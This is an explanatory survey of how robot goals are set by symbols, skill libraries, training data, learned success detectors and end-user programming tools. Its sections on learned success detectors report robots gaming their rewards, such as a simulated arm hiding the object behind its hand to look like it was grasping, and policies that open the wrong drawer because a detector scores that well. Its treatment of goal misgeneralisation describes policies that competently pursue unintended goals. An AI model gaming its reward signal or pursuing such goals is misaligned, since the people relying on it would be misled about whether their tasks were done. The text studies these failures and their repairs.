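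This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what planning requires, not what users want. The symbols are sufficient for working out whether a plan will run, and both plans will. The theorem also allows extra symbols. If the cups have name labels that the camera can read, the man can ask for "my cup", the goal can include the label, and the plan with his daughter's cup will fail the last check. A designer could also penalise using someone else's cup, since the probabilistic version can estimate a plan's expected reward as well as its chance of running. Both approaches need information about ownership from outside the three skills, because a goal can't distinguish the owners unless something in the robot's state does.

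Systems that learn their own symbols may be especially likely to leave such facts out. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (Andersen and Konidaris, 2017) counts a plan as successful if it runs to completion, "regardless of the reward". Its example of an irrelevant fact is whether you have keys in your pocket when you put on a shoe. The keys don't affect the shoe, but they matter to someone about to lock the front door from outside. The agent in the paper chooses what to try next to reduce its uncertainty about preconditions and effects, so it could explore a kitchen for a long time without learning who owns which cup.

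### SayCan and the nearest available skill

Language models let a robot start from an ordinary sentence instead of a formal goal. SayCan, an early system of this kind, controlled a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave each skill a short description, such as "pick up the sponge", and scored every skill at every step:

score = p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ).

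The first factor measures how useful the skill would be, as the probability that a language model gives to the skill's description ℓ as the next step for the instruction i. The second is the estimated probability of completing the skill (c) from the current state s. The robot runs the skill with the highest score, adds its description to the plan and scores all the skills again, until the option "done" scores highest.

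The library had 551 skills, covering seven types of action and 17 objects. The main experiments used only those for picking things up, putting them down and moving around, partly because others, such as opening drawers, were too unreliable. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged that the system chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the second factor, the system planned correctly for only 67% of the instructions, so checking what was possible helped. However, some of the instructions came from people who had been told what the robot could do, so the results are weak evidence of how the system handles requests that the library can't serve.

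One such request was "I spilled something, can you help?" The robot had no skill for wiping, so it did the most useful thing it could, which was to find a sponge and bring it to the person. Ahn and colleagues present this as a good response. It probably is for an office worker, but someone who asked because he can't bend down would still need help wiping the floor.

The score makes such substitutions likely. Suppose the language model gives "find a sponge" a usefulness of 0.30 and "done" a usefulness of 0.05, and the robot has a 0.9 chance of finding the sponge. "Find a sponge" then scores 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. "Done" scores 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, because Ahn and colleagues fixed its second factor at 0.1 so that the robot would stop if nothing was feasible. The score compares each available skill only with the others and with stopping, so a skill can win even if it does only a small part of what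 the person asked for.

Stopping is also a poor way to refuse. The system uses "done" both when it has finished and when it can't do anything useful, so a user who sees the robot stop can't tell why. A lack of feasible skills may also rarely make the robot stop, because the system always treats putting an object down as possible, and moving around a kitchen is usually possible.

Ahn and colleagues also tested a method that substitutes skills more directly. A language model wrote a plan freely, and the system replaced each step with the skill whose description was closest in meaning. This produced correct plans for 74% of the instructions. The method would replace "vacuum the floor" with a skill from the library even if none of the skills involved cleaning.

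### What newer systems do when no skill fits

Later systems check plans more thoroughly. According to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), *LLM+P* translates the request into a formal planning language, and a conventional planner then searches for a plan. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) still multiplies usefulness by feasibility, but it first removes invalid skills and predicts the state after each step to check whether the plan has reached the goal.

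The library still limits the goals a robot can be given. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that tasks requiring missing skills "remain unsupported". The home robot in the *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (2026) has 12 predefined skills. For "Bring me the cup on the desk", a language model chooses and combines skills for moving, finding an object and grasping. This library is not necessarily narrower than SayCan's library of 551 skills, because SayCan counted picking up a sponge and picking up an apple as separate skills.

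Some systems check each skill call with ordinary software before the robot moves. In *ADM-Planner* (2026), a validator checks that the skill exists, that the robot has room to carry the object and that the object belongs at the chosen station. The rules about which object belongs where are part of the task description, so a distinction can come from outside the skill library. A household could have a similar rule about cups if someone wrote it.

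In *FEIJOA*, if the robot's software finds no suitable place for it to stand, it rejects the navigation command, and the language model tries another option. In one test, the robot had to fetch a teddy bear when only one of three was within reach, and in every trial it ended up somewhere it could reach a bear from. That was correct, because any bear would do. If a child had asked for her own bear and the system had missed the word "own", the same mechanism would have led the robot to whichever bear was easiest to reach. The software sends the rejection to the language model, so the child wouldn't necessarily hear about it.

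Another approach is to change the goal openly. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) has a language model write a "safe goal" before it plans. The model must explain how the available skills could achieve each outcome it keeps, and its instructions allow the safe goal to differ from the request. A user who saw both goals could object before the robot moved. For the spill, the robot could say that it can't wipe and offer to bring a sponge. That seems better than silently changing the goal or refusing outright, since many people would still want the sponge.

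### Skills that return a record

In some recent systems, an AI agent writes code to control the robot and reads a record of what each action did. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls these records receipts. A receipt gives the position the agent commanded, the position the arm reached, how far open the gripper is and whether it is holding anything. The agent can therefore notice a failed grasp and try again. In an ablation on ten tasks, ending each run at its first failed action lowered the success rate from 78.5% to 69.0%.

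The full system, RoboScript, learned 50 tasks in a simulator, each from one demonstration and practice. It succeeded in 83.4% of 1,000 runs, compared with 61.7% for the best of the trained action networks, which had 50 demonstrations per task. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in six to ten out of ten runs on each of four tasks.

Receipts help the agent find out whether an action worked, but not whether the task is complete. In the tea example, a receipt would confirm that the gripper was holding a cup, but not whose cup it was. RoboScript checks for completion by comparing its camera images with the end of the demonstration. In 28% to 29% of its failed runs, or about 47 of all 1,000 runs, it accepted a result that the benchmark's test rejected.

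### What a larger library changes

Robots can learn new skills and combine them in new ways, but combining skills doesn't remove all of these limits. A robot that can pick up, carry and put down objects can rearrange a whole kitchen. However, long plans have more chances to fail. FEIJOA's robot completed 81% of tasks that needed one or two skills and 62% of those that needed six or more. Combining skills also can't add a distinction that none of them makes. For example, a sequence of skills can't depend on who owns a cup unless at least one of the skills does.

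Learning a new skill can add new outcomes and new distinctions. A skill for reading labels would let the robot find the man's cup, and a skill for wiping would let it clean up the spill. But the robot may plan with a new skill before it can perform it well. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, it planned correctly for all 21 test requests but carried out only 33% of them. The system assumed that every drawer task was possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer.

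The goals a robot can be given also depend on who decides that a skill is missing. In RoboScript, a coding agent looks for parts of the demonstrations that the existing skills can't explain, and writes new skills for them. If people always clear the table down to a bare surface, nothing in the demonstrations would prompt the agent to write a skill for making room around a pillbox.

A larger library also lets the robot produce more outcomes the user doesn't want. In the earlier example, the man's four objects all start on the table. If the robot can carry any of them to the sink and nowhere else, it can produce 2⁴ = 16 arrangements. He would accept only the one with the dishes in the sink and everything else still on the table. Adding a skill for using the bin raises the total to 3⁴ = 81, but he would still accept only one. Adding a skill for using the shelf raises it to the 256 arrangements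 counted earlier, two of which he would accept. His goal became possible once the robot could move single objects instead of only emptying the table. The bin and shelf skills then added one more arrangement he would accept and 239 he wouldn't.

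## Goals hidden in training data

A vision-language-action model usually has no written success test. Engineers train it on recordings of people operating robots, so its goals depend on what those people did, which recordings the engineers kept and how annotators labelled them.

### Learning from demonstrations

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained a recent model. Operators steer robots by remote control through household chores, while the robots record camera images, joint positions and movements. Annotators describe the recordings in words, such as "clean up the kitchen". Training starts from a vision-language model and adjusts its weights so that the recorded movements become more probable:

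max_θ E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, D for the collection of recordings, a_{t:t+H} for the next short stretch of movement, o_{t−T:t} for the recent observations and C_t for the context. In the company's earlier models, the context was just a short description of the task.

The network does well in training if it predicts what the operator did next. The formula does not represent what the movement is for. If the operators emptied the whole table in every recording labelled "clear the table", the network would learn to do the same, and the robot would put the man's pillbox in the cupboard.

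Engineers also shape the goal when they choose recordings. Many discard the clumsy ones. Ai and colleagues kept them, but had annotators score their quality from 1 to 5 and mark mistakes. When the robot works, its software always requests quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, a model trained with these labels kept improving as the engineers added slower and sloppier recordings, while a model trained without the labels could get worse. But the scores depend on what the annotators consider good quality. If they gave a bare table a 5 and a table with a pillbox on it a 3, the robot would learn to aim for the bare table.

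The instructions themselves may have little influence on what the network learns. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit which found that fewer than 2% of instructions in training datasets were linguistically unique. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) × P(l | a, o).

The first factor is the probability of the action a given only the camera images o. The second measures how well the instruction l fits that action in that scene. Suppose nearly all recordings from one kitchen show a plate going to the sink. Based on the images alone, a movement toward the plate might then have a probability of 0.98 and one toward the cup 0.02. If "pick up the cup" fits the second movement ten times as well as the first, the cup's weight rises to 0.02 × 10 = 0.20, while the plate's stays at 0.98. The robot would reach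 for the cup 0.20 / 1.18 ≈ 17% of the time. These numbers are invented, but several real models do no better.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the scene

Many builders report their models' scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that its test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks, so a model can score over 90% by repeating what it has memorised. They moved objects, reworded instructions, altered the surroundings and set new tasks. Three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, failed almost completely on many of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks.

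In one scene, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on air. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", it picked up the dressing as usual.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while varying seven factors, including the camera angle and the lighting. Rewording the instruction was among the least harmful changes, though it lowered success rates by an average of 25.3 percentage points. To check whether the models had understood the new wording, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, and a model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. They then changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success fell almost to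 zero, and the robots still tended to pick up the soup.

A valid request for another object in the same scene is a better test than a blank or meaningless instruction, which has no right answer and may make the usual task a reasonable guess. A robot that does the usual task after a valid request for something else is clearly wrong. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks for LIBERO scenes. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models and on real robots, with every requested object visible and within reach.

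| Test | Model | Did the requested task | Did the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| | π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulation | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, real robots | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

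FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn from predicting future camera images. That training did not make them follow the new instructions.

The models do process the words to some extent. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal activity, and these identified the requested object with high accuracy even though the robot usually went for another one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted little to the names of absent objects but strongly to empty instructions and to words about direction. *RoboFollow* (2026) reports a more basic weakness in the vision-language parts of the models it tested, which correctly answered only one to three of 20 questions about a scene.

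Training data seem to determine how much the models rely on instructions. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the scene is always the same and only the instruction identifies the task. Fang and colleagues found that without instructions, their three models succeeded in at most 10.2% of runs on these tasks. In another group, each scene goes with one task, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.2% of runs without any instruction. The familiar object also distracts the models. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the scene, average success on the new requests rose from 20% to 40%.

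### Remembering a place

A robot that goes to the wrong object may be following a habit tied to the scene, such as doing what it usually does in a particular kitchen, or one tied to the words, such as going to where the requested object stood during training. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by changing the instruction in some tests and moving the object in others.

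Three of their six models, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location of the scene's usual task regardless of the instruction. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, and π0.5 usually did too. Jiang and colleagues instead observed π0.5 going to the old target. The results may be compatible, because if the requested object had once stood where the old target now stood, a robot going to that place would also pick up the old target.

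Zhang and colleagues then examined two routes by which the instruction can affect π0.5's movements. It can help the network find the named object in the image, which then guides the arm, or it can influence the movement directly. When the researchers moved the object, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the network could locate the moved object, but the direct route usually sent the arm to the old place. Ordinary tests would miss this, because both routes lead to the same spot when the object hasn't moved. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 runs even without the direct route.

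### Repairs

Zhang and colleagues turned their finding into a correction that needs no further training. At each step it strengthens the effect of the route through the image and removes the effect of the direct one. On one set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5's success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Fang and colleagues use a simpler correction. They compute one movement with the instruction (a_l) and another without it (a₀), then exaggerate the difference:

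a = a₀ + ω(a_l − a₀).

With ω above 1, the instruction has more influence than it did in the original model. The better version of this method raised π0.5's success rate on their benchmark from 13.2% to 21.7%. The method can't add a skill that the model lacks, and setting ω too high makes the movements less accurate.

Other repairs change the training data. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models to generate alternative instructions and matching actions for existing recordings of mobile robots. This doubled the success rate in navigation without any new recordings. *CounterAlign* (2026) pairs a good recording with the wrong instruction and uses the pair as an example of what not to do.

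A few extra demonstrations can also help considerably. On a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and zero, one or two of each alternative task. Across four alternative tasks, the robot succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 trials. With the correction added, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30. The samples are small, but they suggest that a household could improve its robot a lot by demonstrating a second task in the same place. The man, for example, could show his robot twice how to take away the dishes and leave everything else.

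### Competent at the wrong goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in new conditions. The policy can become incompetent (capability misgeneralisation), or it can stay competent but pursue an unintended goal (goal misgeneralisation).

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a maze whose start and goal never move during training. One policy might memorise the route and behave randomly anywhere else, which is a failure of capability. Another might learn to navigate to the goal's original location and keep going there after the goal has moved. During training, both would look like a policy that had learned the intended goal.

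The robot that closed its gripper on air could have been replaying a memorised movement, which would be incompetence. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a case closer to goal misgeneralisation. The policy chose the wrong object but still tracked it to a new position, so it was using its cameras to pursue the wrong target. GR00T N1.7 also fits fairly well, since it completed the old task in about nine of ten trials after the instruction had changed.

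Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct and the demonstrations are good. Every recording might show exactly what its operator wanted, yet the wrong goal could fit the recordings as well as the right one, just as many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation also calls for different repairs than a lack of skill does. Better grasping, for example, would help a clumsy robot but not one with the wrong goal.

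Varied training does not always prevent this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training methods in simulated grid worlds. Training for the best average reward over randomly generated worlds still produced policies with the wrong goal, presumably because a policy can score well on average while failing in the few worlds where the wrong goal conflicts with the intended one. The other method concentrates on worlds where the policy has high regret, meaning it gets much less reward than it could. This reduced the problem but did not always remove it. The method would be harder to use with household robots because kitchens are harder to generate than grid worlds.

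### Do broader data and larger models solve the problem?

Some robot builders expect larger datasets and models to reduce these failures, and Ai and colleagues have some of the best evidence that they will. In their training data, robots always put dishes in a dish bin and rubbish in the trash. Their "Reverse Bussing" test asked robots to put the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the trash. Their model π0.7 did much better than the earlier π0.5 and π0.6. It also did better at following sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data.

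Ai and colleagues also tested whether the variety of the data mattered. They trained one model without the 20% of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on new tasks, even though both had the same amount of data. The vision-language model behind the robot model matters too. Zhang and colleagues compared π0.5, π0 and π0-FAST, which all started from the same kind of vision-language model. After general robot training, π0.5's attention still followed an object that had been moved, but π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability.

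Other results suggest that the kind of variety matters. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes such habits to low diversity within individual datasets and large differences between them. For example, if one laboratory records only cups and another only plates, a network can use the room to predict the object. Adding a third laboratory that records only spoons would enlarge the combined dataset without fixing this. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark that separately measures whether a robot attempted the right task, found that more data improved performance almost without exception, but adding recordings of other tasks gave little or no benefit. How a model was pretrained strongly affected how well it followed instructions.

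Scores on LIBERO-Plus have also risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 91.2% with reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03% for another model with no additional training for the harder tests. But a reworded instruction still asks for the usual task, so a model that ignored the words could pass. *RoboSeed* cautions that its scores do not show that the model understands all variations in language.

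The good results for π0.7 and the poor ones for π0.5 also come from different test conditions. Ai and colleagues tested their model, π0.7, without fine-tuning it for particular tasks. The counterfactual tests mostly used models fine-tuned on a narrow set of scenes. Jiang and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, the networks' internal activity was organised more by scene and less by object. Narrow fine-tuning may therefore cause much of the problem. If so, a company could bring the problem back by adapting a capable general model to one customer's kitchen with many recordings of the same few chores.

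Even π0.7 is less reliable outside its training data. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. They admit it is hard to know which tasks are unfamiliar. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes how the robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer with spoken coaching. The staff had collected no recordings of that task, but after a long search they found two in which a robot closed an air fryer.

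Following the words of an instruction more closely doesn't always help the user. If a tired person mixes up the bins and tells the robot to put the dishes in the trash, a robot that followed its old habit instead would save the plates. Habits from training data sometimes reflect what people want but leave unsaid, so a robot that can override them needs another way to notice mistaken instructions.

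### Learned success detectors

Training a robot only by imitation does little to make it better than its demonstrators. Engineers who want further improvement can use reinforcement learning. Many now get the reward from a learned success detector, a network that scores videos of the robot on how well it carried out the instruction, so the robot's goal becomes a high score from the detector.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents two such detectors. Public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it did not fulfil, or by cutting the video short. Their training set has 45,000 episodes with progress scores from 1 to 5. They compared 22 vision-language models on about 2,800 episodes that people had checked. Their own two ranked first and fourth, but no model did well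 on every kind of task. In separate simulations, robots trained with more accurate detectors generally succeeded more often.

Current detectors can be quite accurate on ordinary recordings. *TOPReward* (2026) tested several on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. The best method scored 0.965, and a trained detector called Robometer scored 0.930. These figures are the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

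A robot in training, however, produces unusual recordings, because it tries many behaviours and repeats whichever ones score well, including those that the detector misjudges. In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from people's judgements of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

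Two papers report that when vision-language models judge robots, the robots can earn reward without succeeding at the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learning to assemble a nut collected more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 supplied the reward, training mostly failed because robots learned to look successful. Engineers could detect both failures by measuring true success, which stayed low.

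### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case that is harder to notice in *CriticHack*. They told a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it in simulation with Robometer's score as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong openings by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

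Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each reward:

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with altered video | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The Robometer training would have passed two common checks. The robot's success rate rose, and the detector separated successes from failures fairly well, scoring 0.850 on the measure described above. But in most failures the robot achieved little, and these were easy to recognise. The detector scored 0.539, barely better than guessing, when separating successes from attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer.

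The mathematics of this kind of training explains why both outcomes increased. If training may not move the policy too far from its starting point, the best new policy gives each outcome x the probability

p′(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(r(x) / β),

where p is the old probability, r is the detector's score and β controls how closely the policy must stay to the old one. Suppose the robot begins with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. Let the detector score the first two at 0.6 and the third at 0.2, with β = 0.4. The new shares are then about 30%, 25% and 45%. Wrong-drawer openings become more common because they score above the average attempt, even though they don't score above successes.

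Engineers can use this rule before training. In a second, cube-stacking task, Luo and colleagues used it to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. Wan and colleagues suggest another check, which is to score the robot during training with a panel of detectors that played no part in its reward. That would catch errors peculiar to one detector, but it might miss wrong-drawer openings, because training with Lee and colleagues' larger detector also increased them, along with successes.

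The last row of the table shows the effect of a repair. Luo and colleagues re-rendered the videos with every object that the instruction did not name back in its original position, then had Robometer score them again. The robot was now neither rewarded nor penalized for opening the upper drawer, because the new videos didn't show what had happened there. If the man asked his robot to take the plate to the sink, this reward would be the same whether the pillbox stayed on the table or fell on the floor.

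## How people tell robots what they want: steps, outcomes and plain language

Designers and training data determine much of a robot's goal in advance, but users supply part of it with each request. A user can list the steps the robot should take, name the outcome it should produce, or ask in ordinary language. All three kinds of request leave things out, and some add requirements the user doesn't care about.

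### Three ways to ask for lunch

*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes a caregiver who wants a robot to bring lunch to a care home resident. The caregiver could list the steps: go to the cafeteria, pick up a tray, go to the food station, wait for the food, go to the resident and give them the food. Or the caregiver could name the outcome, "lunch delivered", and let the robot's planner work out the steps.

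At midday the resident is usually in the recreation area, but the home's rules require residents to eat in their rooms. The goal "lunch delivered" doesn't include this rule, so a robot that handed over the tray in the recreation area would have achieved it. The list of steps has the same problem, because "go to the resident" would also send the robot to the recreation area.

| Form of request | Example | What it leaves out | What it may add |
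|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | "Go to the cafeteria, pick up a tray..." | The rule about rooms, and the purpose of each step | A fixed order and route, even if a nurse already has the tray |
| Outcome | "Lunch delivered" | The rule about rooms, and how to treat the resident | Little, if the outcome is the right one |
| Ordinary language | "Could you take her lunch over and then check on the man next door?" | Whatever a colleague would already know | An order, if "then" was only a figure of speech |

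Porfirio and colleagues solve the problem with two outcomes in sequence: the resident knows that lunch is coming, then lunch is delivered. In the full version, the robot waits for the resident to acknowledge the alert before it brings a full tray to the resident's table. If the resident dismisses the alert, perhaps because another caregiver has already served lunch, the robot returns to its base. This program still relies on the resident going to their room after acknowledging the alert. If the resident said "thank you" and kept playing cards, the food would go cold. The caregiver could make the robot wait until the resident was in the room, if the robot could detect this.

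### Programming with outcomes

The lunch program runs on Polaris, a tablet tool that Porfirio and colleagues built for people who are not programmers. The user draws a diagram of checkpoints, each listing facts that must be true when the robot gets there, such as "the tray is full". Lines between checkpoints set the order and can include conditions that the robot must wait for. The planner decides almost everything if the user draws only one checkpoint, and much less if the user draws ten. A second screen, the Plan Visualizer, shows the actions the planner has chosen. The caregiver could see there that the tray was heading for the recreation area.

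Porfirio and colleagues tested Polaris with 32 people at the US Naval Research Laboratory, some of whom knew robots well and others hardly at all. Participants imagined that they had hosted a dinner and were washing a plate and a cup at a counter. The robot had to bring them the dirty dishes and put the clean ones in a cupboard. They had ten minutes to write a program, which a real robot then carried out. Seventeen participants had the Plan Visualizer and the other 15 did not.

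A correct program needed a condition telling the robot to wait until the dishes were on the drying rack. Without that condition, the robot assumed a dish was still on the counter and stopped when it couldn't find the dish there. Only 14 of the 32 participants wrote programs that were correct or nearly so, meaning the robot could achieve at least three of four outcomes (plate clean, cup clean, plate in the cupboard and cup in the cupboard).

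The Plan Visualizer helped somewhat. Plans from the group that had it left significantly less work for a person to do by hand, and most other measures were also better for that group, but not significantly. The eight participants who used it to check or repair their programs averaged 3.6 outcomes out of four, and the four who ignored it averaged 0.75. However, participants chose how much to use it, and those more familiar with robots tended to write better programs, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

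In interviews, three participants suggested that the task was hard because they found it more natural to think about what the robot should do than about which facts should be true afterwards. The study had no group that listed actions, so it can't show whether participants would have done better that way. In *Goals vs. Actions as User-Facing Representations for Robot Programming*, Tran proposed making that comparison with an extended version of Polaris.

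### Are outcomes easier to specify than steps?

A larger study with a different tool, *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did compare them. It randomly assigned 409 people to one of four ways of programming a simulated home robot. Each person programmed three chores, such as delivering coffee to someone who might be in any room. The outcome-only group stated goals, and software computed the robot's behaviour from them. Another group stated goals and also had to choose which actions and facts the software should consider.

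| Way of programming | Correct programs | Average length in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| List of steps | 72% | 6.2 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 |
| Outcomes only | 60% | 2.8 |
| Outcomes, actions and facts | 51% | 8.7 |

Outcome-only programs were less than half as long as lists of steps, but people took about as long to write them and got them wrong more often. On a chore with many possible arrangements, such as one where a toy could be in any of several rooms, step lists lost their advantage, and the outcome-only group was right significantly more often than the group writing if-then rules. This is probably because "the toy is in the playroom" is the same goal wherever the toy starts.

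Of the people who got an outcome-only program wrong, 34% had written a goal for every step instead of just the final result. Another 20% had written a goal that didn't fit what the robot could perceive. The robot sensed only the room it was in and remembered nothing about the others, so to confirm that no mail was left on the porch, it presumably had to be there. Even a simple outcome could therefore require the user to know how the robot would check it.

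*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) also found that people turn steps into goals. Fifteen people watched videos of simulated robots and cars, then tried to select the facts that would make a planner produce the same behaviour. Only 18% of their goals were correct. The most common mistake was to include something that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. The robot can't satisfy such a goal because it can't hold the suitcase and have put it down at the same time. When the same people assigned points to facts and actions instead, 47% of their answers were correct, since a robot can collect points for holding the suitcase and still put it down later.

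Much of this difficulty may come from the interface. When Rani and colleagues marked the moments in the videos when facts stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of their goals right. But a caregiver asking for lunch has no such video, because the robot hasn't yet done what they want.

Rani and colleagues call a specification underspecified if some other behaviour satisfies it as well as the intended one does. It is overspecified if a shorter specification would pick out the intended behaviour just as well. They expected people to underspecify more often than overspecify, but found the opposite. The result may not carry over to a care home, because participants chose from a list of only six or seven relevant facts for each task. The researchers had already decided which facts might matter, so nobody could overlook something like the rule about eating in one's room.

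The paper also proves that some requests can't be expressed as end states. Suppose a planner always chooses the plan with the fewest actions, and the robot can get from one state to another in a single action. Then no end-state goal can make the robot take a longer route between them. Any plan with the detour can be shortened by skipping it and still end in the same state, so the planner will never choose the detour. If the caregiver wanted the robot to pass the nurses' station so that someone could check the tray for allergens, the goal "lunch delivered" couldn't require that, but a Polaris checkpoint could, and so could an extra fact recording that a nurse had seen the tray.

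Rani and colleagues conclude that rewards are more expressive, because any such detour is optimal under some reward function. But the reward in their proof is zero everywhere, the degenerate case that Ng and Russell described. That reward makes every route equally good, so it gives the robot no reason to pass the nurses' station.

### From a list of steps to what matters

Since people tend to write steps, a tool could let them do so and then remove the detail they don't care about. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) presents such a method. In one example, a nurse tells a robot to get medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand the medication to the patient. On the way to the room, the robot meets the patient in the hallway. If it follows the steps literally, it will go to the empty room first and then come back.

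Distill has five phases:

1. **Natural language.** The user describes the task in their own words.
2. **Trace.** The user builds a list of steps from a menu of actions, such as "grab ibuprofen".
3. **Filter.** The software removes steps that the robot would work out for itself. The user can restore these or remove others.
4. **Abstract.** For each remaining step, the user chooses whether the robot must perform that particular action or only achieve its postcondition.
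5. **Group.** The user sorts the steps into groups. The robot can do the steps within a group in any order, but must finish one group before starting the next.

The filter starts from a later step, such as "hand the ibuprofen to the patient", and uses a planner to find the shortest way to achieve that step's effects. It then goes back through the user's earlier steps and removes each one that also appears in the planner's solution, stopping at the first that doesn't. It repeats this until it can remove nothing more. If the user wrote "go to the pharmacy, grab the ibuprofen, go to the patient's room, hand it over", only the last step would remain. If the user had started with a visit to the nurses' station, the filter would keep that visit, because the planner wouldn't have included it.

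The filter therefore keeps detours whether the user intended them or added them by mistake. It can also remove a step the user intended. Suppose a nurse wants the ibuprofen to come from the pharmacy because the pharmacist checks the dose. The filter would drop "go to the pharmacy" because the nearest ibuprofen is already there. If someone later left a bottle on a ward, the robot might take that one. The nurse can restore the step in the third phase, but only if they foresee the problem.

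### The Distill study

Li and Porfirio recruited 61 people online and had them use a web page with a map of a hospital. They gave 30 participants two outcomes to achieve, in no particular order: the patient must have ibuprofen, and the doctor in intensive care must have an X-ray file. The other 31 chose their own outcomes. A few people dropped out or gave unusable answers, which left 28 in the first group and 30 in the second for the analysis of steps.

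| Average number of steps | Set outcomes | Own outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| As the user wrote them | 9.52 | 5.93 |
| After the software's filter | 4.52 | 3.10 |
| After the user's changes | 3.90 | 3.23 |

With set outcomes, 21 of the 28 filtered lists achieved both outcomes, five achieved one and two achieved neither. Users then reviewed the lists and chose between actions and postconditions, but these later phases didn't change the numbers. Li and Porfirio note that the filter can't detect a mistaken step. The table's averages for set outcomes cover only the 21 successful lists.

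The researchers then moved objects to random places in the simulated hospital. A planner turned each version of the request into a complete plan, including the walking and grasping that the user had left out. The table gives the average number of actions in these plans.

| Version of the request | Set outcomes, original places | Set outcomes, objects moved | Own outcomes, original places | Own outcomes, objects moved |
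|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the user wrote it | 22.29 | 25.10 | 10.69 | 11.52 |
| After the software's filter | 20.05 | 19.62 | 10.41 | 10.41 |
| After the user's changes | 19.71 | 20.95 | 9.83 | 9.83 |
| After choosing actions or postconditions | 19.05 | 17.76 | 9.59 | 9.52 |

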